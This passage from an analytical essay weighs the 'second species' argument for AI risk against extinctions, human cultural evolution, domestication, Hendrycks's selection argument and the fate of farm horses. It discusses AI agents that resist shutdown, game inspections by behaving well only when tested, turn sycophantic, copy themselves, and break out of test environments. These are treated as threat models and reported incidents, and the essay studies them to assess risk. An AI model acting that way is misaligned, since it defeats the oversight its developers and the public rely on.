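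More independent cases of newcomers would help in estimating the rate. He mentions two possible ones but doesn't include them in his averages. Cyanobacteria may have set off a global freeze, and the first burrowing worms may have wiped out the soft-bodied animals that lived before them. Including these cases would also mean counting the enormous number of other new species that caused nothing similar.

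The other factor, the share of species lost, has a different problem. A 50% loss of megafauna species implies a 50% chance of extinction only for a species we know nothing else about, and we know a good deal about humans. For instance, mammals of about human weight lost a smaller share of their species than the largest animals did, but humans breed slowly, as the hardest-hit animals did.

But humans are far more numerous and widespread than the moas or the Neanderthals, and they keep stores of food, medicine and knowledge in many places. A newcomer that killed nearly everyone might still leave enough survivors to start again. These advantages lower the chance of extinction much more than the chance of marginalization, since a large, widespread population can lose control of its affairs even if few of its members die.

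Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking that his species figures are too low for AI, because AI might be far more intelligent than humans in absolute terms and might improve itself. He accepts that they could instead be too high, since people may get to design it. He regards all the biological causes of extinction, such as disease and overhunting, as examples of a newcomer spreading through an ecosystem and using it without regard to its neighbours, as AI might. That description fits the farmers of Madagascar better than the grey squirrels, because the virus the squirrels carried would have killed red squirrels even if the two species had eaten entirely different food.

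People can also study earlier extinctions and discuss the danger before advanced AI exists, which should lower the risk if they act on what they learn. No victim in these cases had a comparable warning. A mammoth in Siberia, for example, had no way to learn what had happened to mammoths elsewhere. A rate calculated from these cases therefore can't be used to estimate how much a warning lowers the risk.

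## Did the winners win because they were more intelligent?

The extinction rates from past cases apply to AI only to the extent that AI shares whatever made the newcomers dangerous. Bostrom and most others who use the second species argument think this was intelligence. If they are right, an AI that outthinks people has the trait that made *Homo sapiens* dangerous. But humans also differ from other animals in how much they learn from one another, how many of them work together, and what they carry with them, such as rats and germs. An AI might be more intelligent than people and have none of these advantages.

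### Intelligence and extinction in other species

Most animals that are cleverer than their neighbours have no power over them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of chimpanzees and mice, and AI Impacts gives that of elephants and moths. AI Impacts also notes that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. So it also matters which abilities a newcomer has. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still be bad at whatever it takes to control land or governments.

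A newcomer also doesn't need intelligence to cause extinctions. In the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when about three-quarters of all species died out. One suspected cause is the spread of land plants, which changed the atmosphere, and many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. The cyanobacteria that Freitas-Groff mentions are single-celled, and they gave off oxygen as waste. That oxygen may have destroyed the methane that kept the early Earth warm.

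Richards and colleagues conclude that greater intelligence is not the main factor when one species exterminates another. They also say they know of no non-human species that has wiped out a less intelligent one. They seem to have overlooked the cats that helped exterminate island birds, though the birds' lack of defences may have mattered more than the cats' intelligence.

The second species argument is compatible with these examples. Many house fires start by accident, but that is no reason to worry less about arson. The argument does depend on humans having won because of their intelligence, though, since most of its evidence comes from the human case.

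Some of the harm people did came from species that travelled with them. Rats reached remote islands because people were clever enough to build ships, but the rats then ate birds' eggs without human help. AI systems have no parasites or stowaways of this kind, so these losses are weaker evidence about AI than the losses from hunting are.

### Learning from other people

Psychologists such as Steven Pinker argue that humans succeeded because they can work out cause and effect in a strange place and invent the traps, tools and poisons they need there. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats that people occupy. They attribute human success to *cumulative culture*, in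 which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds its own improvements.

Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped his two ships at King William Island. The crew had a large library, food for three years and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. In winter they hunted seals for food by finding breathing holes under the snow and standing motionless beside them, sometimes for hours, with harpoons made of antler and bone. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and asked the Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

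Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as Amundsen's, so their different outcomes seem to come from what they had learned. Group size may also have mattered, since Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had only six companions.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a cleaner comparison, because the same people lost a technology and later regained it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about forty years while their numbers fell. Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, and the population grew again. Nothing suggests that the Polar Inuit had become less intelligent during those forty years.

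Individual reasoning can even lead to worse results than following a recipe without understanding it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Cooks make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Stopping as soon as the bitterness had gone would seem a sensible way to save effort, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years.

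In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich attributes human dominance to "collective brains" rather than innate intelligence. *What makes us smart* (Henrich 2023) points out that culture also makes individuals better thinkers, since people learn tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions. When we compare an educated adult with a gorilla, the adult's abilities therefore already reflect thousands of years of other people's work. Carlsmith concedes that a human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

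But culture needs some intelligence. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simulated learners build virtual artefacts on a computer. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, yet groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Culture also benefits when people mix widely. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace cumulative culture to the way hunter-gatherers live and cooperate with non-relatives and often move between camps, so that a discovery made in one camp can reach many others.

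### Why numbers might matter

A large population can build up knowledge that a small one loses, even if people in both are equally intelligent. Henrich used a model of the loss of complex tools in Tasmania to show how this could happen. In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount *α*, but attempts vary, and a few learners surpass the teacher. If *β* measures the variation and *N* is the number of learners, average skill changes by *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *α* each generation.

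If *α* is seven times *β*, skill declines in any population of fewer than about 600 learners and grows in any larger one. A group of 300 would gradually forget how to make its best tools, while a group of 3,000 would improve them.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* suggests that this result may depend on two strong assumptions: that exceptional performers are fairly common and that learners reliably pick them out. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if a complex technology is defined differently, and that we can't tell from the available evidence which definition is right. The effect of population size is therefore plausible but unproven.

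If population size does matter, it could explain the contrast between Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* without any difference in intelligence. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* suggests that the two may have had similar mental capacities, while genetic estimates give Neanderthals an effective population only a third as large. *On the antiquity of language* puts the Neanderthal population of Europe at about a tenth of the *H. sapiens* population that replaced it, and attributes the Neanderthals' simpler technology largely to their smaller population. But better techniques also feed more people, so if *H. sapiens* invented them because it was more intelligent, its larger population would be a result of its intelligence, and the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

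### The long delay

*Homo sapiens* originated more than 300,000 years ago, according to Live Science's *'Huge surprise' reveals how some humans left Africa 50,000 years ago*. Most of the extinctions described earlier happened in the last 60,000 years. So for at least four-fifths of its history, the species was presumably about as intelligent as it is now but did comparatively little damage. This is partly because people in Africa could not hunt marsupials in Australia. But some groups left Africa much earlier and died out.

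*Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and Cerasoni, 2025) uses dated archaeological sites to estimate the range of conditions in which people lived in Africa over the past 120,000 years. From about 70,000 years ago, people seem to have moved into forests and deserts they had used much less before. Earlier migrants had apparently left Africa in wet periods, when the Sahara and Arabia were easier to cross. The later migrants who succeeded left when the route was harder, but they came from populations that had learned to live in difficult places.

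*Before Dispersing out of Africa, Humans Learned to Thrive in Diverse Habitats* (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, 2025) reports no apparent new technology that would explain this success. It suggests that contact between groups increased and spread ideas, which opened up more land and led to still more contact. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, described the result to the New York Times as "a more connected species" (Zimmer, 2025). This explanation is conjecture, because the sites record where people lived but not how often they met or what they taught each other.

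The main alternative is that human brains improved late, perhaps around 100,000 years ago. But *The acheulean handaxe* points out that many signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, vanish between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. A genetic improvement in the brain would be unlikely to come and go like that, but skills could easily do so if groups shrank and lost touch with one another, as the Polar Inuit did.

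### A threshold for intelligence

Defenders of the second species argument can reply that intelligence matters only once a species has enough of it to begin accumulating knowledge. Humans have passed that threshold, but elephants and chimpanzees have not, which is why they don't threaten moths and mice. This is a good answer to the animal counterexamples. Boyd and colleagues themselves find no convincing case of another species gradually building up complex skills that its members could not learn alone.

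The reply fits the timing less well. *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene* (Bownds, 2024) reports that Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault analysed stone tools from the last 3.3 million years and found that they stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago. If people crossed the threshold then, more than half a million years passed before most of the large animals disappeared. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) adds that cumulative culture may have begun before Neanderthals and modern humans separated. In that case both species had crossed the threshold, so crossing it can't explain why only one survived.

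A slow start in the growth of human know-how could explain the delay. If know-how had doubled every 60,000 years from 600,000 years ago (an invented rate), it would have doubled nine times by 60,000 years ago, with half of the total added in the last doubling. The early gains would have been hard to notice. But steady growth doesn't explain why modern behaviour appeared, vanished and returned, or why one group of *H. sapiens* died out at Ranis while others spread across the world.

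Intelligence was probably necessary for human dominance, since no other species has built up knowledge as humans have. But it was not sufficient, and the sudden rise of *H. sapiens* probably owed more to what people knew and how well they were connected than to intelligence.

### Which of these advantages AI could have

Unlike *H. sapiens* among the mammoths, an AI somewhat cleverer than any individual would face billions of people with libraries, armies and companies. As Carlsmith notes, the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. But developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems begin with much of what people took thousands of years to learn. They can also ask people about skills that nobody has written down. In this they are more like Amundsen, who learned Arctic survival skills from the Inuit, than Franklin, who did not.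 The long delay before humans became dominant is therefore a poor guide to how long AI would take.

AI's clearest advantage is that it can be copied. A hunter may need years to train a successor, and an epidemic can kill them both, but anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI model and keep a backup. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying reduces *α* to zero, so no skill is ever lost. If all the copies also behaved identically, *β* would be zero too, and their skill would never grow. Real copies vary because they work on different tasks and their outputs are partly random, but they probably share many blind spots. Derex and Boyd found that innovation was greatest in large populations that were only partially connected, so thousands of copies that shared everything would lose some of the benefit of partial connection.

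Computers are also fast. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Carlsmith puts the clock speed of modern chips at about ten million times that. This ratio greatly overstates the difference in thinking speed, because a chip does very little in a single step and billions of neurons work at once. Speed also helps less when an AI has to wait for an experiment or a delivery.

Evidence on whether groups of AI agents outperform single ones is mixed. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several assistants scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. But it also said that such systems use about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, and that in another test the amount of text used explained most of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more text, which is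 still an advantage for anyone who can afford it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified fourteen ways in which teams of agents go wrong. For example, agents ignored what others had told them or failed to pass on information that another agent needed.

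Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and newer ones may coordinate better. The tests also measured how well a team did on separate tasks, whereas human groups gained their advantage by keeping what they learned and improving it over many generations. An AI model doesn't normally change while it works, so one copy's discoveries reach the others only if they go into shared files or developers use them in training. Agents that maintained and improved shared files for years would be much closer to the humans who spread across the world than a team that starts afresh on every task.

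## Does it matter that AI is designed and did not evolve in the wild?

One objection to the second species argument is that people design AI, whereas orangutans did not invent humans. None of the displaced species had any say in what displaced it, whether that was the settlers who ate the moas or the tree snake that ate the birds of Guam. People who build AI systems choose what the systems learn from, test them before release and withdraw the ones that disappoint. Some people who raise this objection conclude that the rise of humans is no evidence at all about AI.

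That goes too far. An elderly man may choose his guardian with great care, but once the guardian controls his house and bank accounts, he depends on the guardian as much as if a court had picked a stranger. The gorilla comparison is about this kind of dependence, and it applies no matter how the more capable party got there. Still, the man's choice does affect how the guardian is likely to treat him, and design might likewise make AI treat people much better than past newcomers treated those already there.

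### What developers control

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that evolution produced the human brain without tools that AI developers rely on, including a designer, a training pipeline and an objective function, which is a formula for scoring how well a system does. Developers write such a formula and then use a procedure called gradient descent to improve the system's score. A large system contains billions of adjustable numbers. The procedure works out whether raising each one slightly would increase or reduce the system's errors, then shifts them all a little in the direction that reduces them. After enough repetitions, the system rarely makes errors of the kind the formula counts. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens this to natural selection, because settings that work persist, but describes it as a strong and highly directed form of selection.

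Natural selection gave every past newcomer species a drive to survive, but training an AI to minimize errors rewards survival only if surviving reduces those errors. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun for the argument that AI systems therefore have no reason to develop a drive for dominance, however intelligent they become.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects biological comparisons for a different reason. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that engineers have a kind of responsibility for their systems that people don't have towards true evolution. She is right about responsibility, but we can know whom to blame for a dangerous system without knowing how likely one is. Designed things can still fail, as some bridges have.

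### Competition as a form of selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between developers will shape AI more than the developers' intentions will. Natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever three conditions hold, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, since companies use many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works best. Web browsers already evolve in this way. Microsoft made it hard to remove Internet Explorer from its computers, but people stopped using it, and the browser that replaced it runs on the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

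From there Hendrycks reasons step by step to a loss of human control. Companies and armies adopt AI agents because rivals that use them are faster and cheaper. At first people check the agents' work, but after months without a mistake they stop checking to save money. They then give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it tends to get better results, and other companies copy it. Agents that resist shutdown or become essential to a power grid also last longer. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and the original developers' intentions no longer have much influence.

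Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others. His example is a parasitic fluke that, without intending to, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. His comparison of AI with an invasive species makes sense under this definition, since the brown tree snake also did its damage without malice. But the snake already had its appetite when it reached Guam, whereas AI systems would have to acquire their selfishness while people were building and using them.

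Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a formula for how traits spread that does not involve genes. In its simplest form, where copies are exact, the average of a trait changes each round by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more copies. Suppose 1% of agents follow the looser rule about the law, and businesses copy them 10% more than the others. After one round, their share is about 1.1%. The ratio of loose agents to strict ones grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after about 48 rounds half of all agents are loose, possibly without anyone having wanted that.

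If regulators and customers also catch and remove 15% of the loose agents in every round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.85, or 0.935, each round, and the loose agents gradually disappear. Any removal rate above about 9% has this effect. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both versions of the example, so they don't determine by themselves which kind of agent will spread.

### Domestication as a rival model

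Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that natural selection produces selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing. They point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but has often favoured obedience and low aggression, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. They think domestication, which they define by control over reproduction, is the better comparison for AI. People decided which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

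AI development differs from ordinary evolution in other ways. Developers can make large changes deliberately, whereas evolution mostly works through small, undirected ones. They also borrow freely from competitors, so a new system has no clear line of descent. Boudry and Friederich think both differences weaken the comparison with natural selection. But borrowing could speed up the spread of a dangerous trait. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this borrowing to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different bacteria, without waiting for the right mutations.

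Competition can make a product safer if buyers want safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on their safety records and face strict regulation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline. A company whose AI agent cheats other people may profit from the cheating, so preventing that kind of harm depends much more on regulators than on customers.

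Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that a general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a plane, and that its developers don't understand its inner workings as well as engineers understand a wing. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Domestication is a much more reassuring reference class than the extinctions. If people have domesticated forty kinds of animal and none has taken control from them, the chance that the next one will is about 2% by Laplace's rule. But in every case the breeders were more capable than the animal, so this record is weak evidence about what happens when people try to breed something cleverer than themselves.

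The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised this problem in a paper published in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and although the computers now play far better than any human, they are no harder to control. But a chess program represents nothing except a chess position, so it couldn't interfere with its programmers however well it played. An AI agent with access to email, money and its own code would be a much better test.

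### What breeders got besides what they wanted

Domestication has also produced many traits that nobody wanted. Breeders gave pugs and bulldogs the flat faces that buyers liked, but this also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In the 1960s American plant breeders introduced the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, but withdrew it within a few years because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potatoes have often turned poisonous in this way. They compare modern AI developers to early breeders, who knew which traits ran in families but not how inheritance worked.

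Selection can also favour a harmful trait directly, if the breeder measures the wrong thing. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in groups and breeds from the hen in each group that lays the most eggs. A hen may lay the most because she is healthy, or because she pecks the others away from the food. The farmer can't tell which by counting eggs, so he may end up with aggressive hens that lay fewer eggs than the original flock. He would do better to breed from every hen in the group that lays the most.

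AI systems already show a mild version of the same effect. Boudry describes them as cooperative to the point of being risk-averse and sycophantic, and takes this as a sign that domestication is working. It does suggest that pressure from users and companies makes the systems more agreeable, but few people are looking for flattery when they buy an AI system. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, developers who train on those ratings will get some flattery along with the helpfulness they wanted.

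The breeders could correct their mistakes because the mistakes were easy to detect. A vet can hear a pug wheeze and a lab can measure the toxin in a potato, and neither the pug nor the potato can hide the problem during a test. An AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test would be harder to correct, because the fault itself would keep testers from finding it.

Some of the invaders described earlier were domestic animals or their descendants, such as the cats that helped wipe out island birds and the pigs in Hawaii's forests. Boudry and Friederich call the domestication of cats incomplete at best, since most cats choose their own mates. The cats did no comparable harm to the people who kept them, but they killed animals whose interests had played no part in how cats were bred. People who don't own or control AI systems could be in a similar position to those animals.

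### If AI systems reproduce on their own

A domesticated animal *goes feral* when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, which they call "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, in the abstract of their April 2026 paper, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. The dispute is mostly about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

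Blind selection works in software. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The programs evolved into parasites, and then into parasites of parasites, without anyone choosing those traits. Tierra runs in a closed environment, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think a more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closer to an ecosystem. It takes an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and keeps the new version if it performs well enough on coding tests. Boudry objects that people still wrote the tests, which largely decide which agents have successors. He seems right, since the people who write the tests set the criteria for selection, as a breeder does.

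The people who breed AI systems need not work together, since anyone can download and modify some models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that with so many users and competitors choosing, the result is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers also bred crops without any central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. This is a fair answer to the worry that every AI system will turn selfish, but it is less reassuring if one bad lineage would be enough to cause harm.

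Imperfect control can make matters worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria behind. In the earlier example, loose agents died out when people removed 15% of them in every round. Suppose that at the start one loose agent in a thousand, or one in 100,000 of the whole population, can hide what it does and escape removal. The total number of loose agents falls for many rounds, and the policy seems to be working, but after about 121 rounds half of all agents are hidden loose ones. Boudry and Friederich would say that developers are unlikely to keep the same tests for 121 rounds. They know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without an effective response from the designers. That defence depends on developers continuing to look for faults that their existing tests miss.

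Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, but doubts that they would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a disaster, and he thinks well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the bad ones. He also argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. That holds for species with a long shared history, but the brown tree snake, the rosy predator snail and the chytrid fungus were newcomers, and they exterminated species that had no defences against them. Boudry makes an exception for humans, who he says wiped out large animals because they were uniquely intelligent and faced "large and dumb animals". That exception might be the relevant precedent if AI became more intelligent than humans.

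Regulators would need something they can measure to tell whether an AI system is close to going feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague to base regulation on. They propose formally assessing how far a system, including the software around the model, could evolve.

Humans and AI might also evolve together. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in September 2025 that the two could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025)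 links this to humans and AI growing more dependent on each other.

For that to happen, human–AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, according to *When does a tool become part of an individual?* from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. A person who uses a chatbot at work doesn't meet these conditions, because her children don't inherit the arrangement. If families or companies began to pass such arrangements on, humans could stop being independent without anyone dying, much as a Neanderthal tribe could have disappeared through intermarriage. That would be a form of marginalization, though people might welcome it.

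### Do trained systems do what their developers intended?

The evidence so far is mixed, and the two sides interpret some of it in opposite ways. Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on tests of *alignment* with their developers' intentions. Rinehart credits competition, which gives companies that want to release new models a strong incentive to improve their alignment tools. When a model behaves deceptively, developers usually retrain it and select against the behaviour in the next release, as the domestication model predicts.

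Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases breaking into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but worry that a system able to copy itself could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers raised this incident in reply to Boudry in *What Does AI Want?*.

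Boudry thinks such behaviour only looks like the work of an agent with its own aims. Language models learn from human writing, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do, just as it will write declarations of love in a romance. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to self-preservation, from the narrow targets that people give to software. In his view, a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on the deception. This may well be a good account of what happens inside the models, but a model that deceives someone while imitating a story can still do harm. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

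Developers themselves may also be closing the gap between the two kinds of goal. *Instrumental succession* accepts that today's AI systems have only the goals that people give them. It argues that the people in charge of a powerful AI will seek resources and protection for it, because these help it do its job, and will gradually hand that work over to the AI. A company might first pay for more computing power whenever its AI needs some, then give the AI a budget, and finally let it decide how to earn the money. The AI would end up doing much of what Hendrycks fears, even though nobody had bred it to be selfish and it had never rebelled.

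Boudry and Friederich argue that the fear of AI systems hiding their motives from developers is circular. A system would hide selfish goals only if it already had them, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But a system could have a reason to deceive developers without being selfish, if training mistakenly gave it a goal they didn't intend. Suppose developers reward a system for closing customer complaints, and it learns to get complaints marked as closed whether or not the customers are satisfied. If it could also predict that inspectors would retrain it for this, it would close more complaints in the long run by behaving well during inspections. Boudry and Friederich leave outside the scope of their paper the idea of *instrumental convergence*, that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. Boudry later calls this idea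 weak and speculative. So even if they are right that AI will not evolve to be selfish, its design could still fail in other ways.

Testing also has a statistical limit. Müller and colleagues point out that as systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of a million. Testers who try 100,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by outward behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, so a rare flaw can harm many more people at once than a single dog can.

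### What design changes

People design AI, which gives them an influence over it that no displaced species had over its competitors or predators. This is a good reason to expect a lower risk than the extinction record suggests, but how much lower depends on how well the influence works. People deliberately introduced both the rosy predator snail and various insects that eat weeds. The insects seldom did serious harm to other plants, while the snail wiped out native snails. The snail was a far riskier choice because it is a generalist predator, whereas the insects feed on a few kinds of plant. A general-purpose AI agent is more like the snail in that respect, because its usefulness comes from being able to do many things.

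The influence is also spread across many developers, some more careful than others. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of building a system that does what they intend, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. If they used the same methods, they would be more likely to succeed together, but also more likely to fail together. Hendrycks expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete the rest, so in his view a single failure could undo the other developers' success. If Boudry is right that well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, it would be enough for most developers to succeed.

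## Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

Even an AI with badly chosen goals might spare people if it couldn't keep running without them. Butler thought in 1863 that machines would look after humans for this reason. Richards and colleagues make a modern version of the argument, pointing out that people supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and that AI systems can't maintain themselves. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognize that it needed people as much as they need the plants that produce their oxygen, so it would try to preserve people. Richards and colleagues therefore think *mutualism*, a relationship between species from which both benefit, is far more likely to develop than competition.

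They accept that this could change. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and construction, and ran the supply chains, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. But they expect the path to such an economy to be long, and think people could intervene at each major step. In case an AI tries to manipulate people into building power plants for it, they suggest investing in the kind of training and software that already protects people against phishing emails.

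An AI could also get people's help without tricking them. Companies already build data centers to make money, and an AI with a budget could pay for electricity and repairs as any business does. An AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if enough of them can refuse to supply the AI at the same time.

### Obligate and facultative partners

Biologists call a mutualism *obligate* if a species can't survive without its partner, and *facultative* if it benefits from the partner but can manage alone. Most fig species rely on one or a few species of wasp to pollinate them, and those wasps can breed only inside figs. Without the wasps the trees would produce no seeds, so the relationship is obligate on both sides. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves catch rodents more easily when they walk among herds of gelada monkeys. They usually leave the young monkeys alone, although these would be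 easy prey, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators in return. But the wolves can hunt rodents by themselves, so their side of the relationship is facultative.

AI systems currently cannot operate without people, but that may not last. Figs and their wasps have stayed together for tens of millions of years, partly because neither can seek a substitute for the other, whereas companies spend heavily on finding substitutes for human workers. People may also come to depend more on AI while AI depends less on them. If AI systems ran the power grid for long enough, there might be no one left who knew how to run it without them.

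AI's dependence on people protects them only while AI has no substitute for them, and only if AI systems act on it. Working horses lost their protection when people found a substitute. Wild bees have suffered even though people have no full substitute for them.

### Working horses after the tractor

American farmers once depended on horses and mules for nearly all their heavy work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, traced what happened as tractors spread. The yearly rates below are calculated from Csorba's counts.

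| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average yearly decline since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | – |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 2.9% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10% |

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba cites a 1943 study from the American South that found replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

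The number of farm horses and mules began to fall while tractors were still poor substitutes for them. By 1940 it had fallen by 44%, so the animals were losing their protection before people stopped needing them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that even in that year most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Engines kept improving until they could do practically everything that horses did. A farmer in 1940 might not have expected this, because railways had replaced stagecoaches a century earlier and still left horses plenty of work hauling goods to and from stations.

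Farmers bore their horses no ill will, but they bred fewer of them and sold many of the rest. Between 1948 and 1958, inspected plants slaughtered a number of horses equal to about 40% of the fall in the farm horse population, mostly for dog and cat food. Many of the remaining animals had little work. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

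The economic principle of *comparative advantage* implies that some work will still be worth giving to workers who face a better substitute, but not that the work will pay for their keep. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still does better to let him type while she sees clients. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that many readers raised the case of horses after he claimed human work would keep its value alongside AGI. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, yet their numbers collapsed. If a horse did work worth $200 a year and ate $300 worth of hay, its owner was better off without it.

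Horses still exist because people like them. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts the number in the United States at 6.65 million in 2023, including those kept off farms. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) says people now use them mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. Thoroughbreds, which people breed for racing, multiplied as plow horses disappeared, from about 2,000 registered foals a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s.

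People would have several advantages over the horses. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote or strike, and their owners decided how many foals were born. If human work lost its value, no owner would be deciding how many children were born. The horse case is therefore stronger evidence that a useful population loses bargaining power when a substitute arrives than that it dies out.

### Bees and the people who need them

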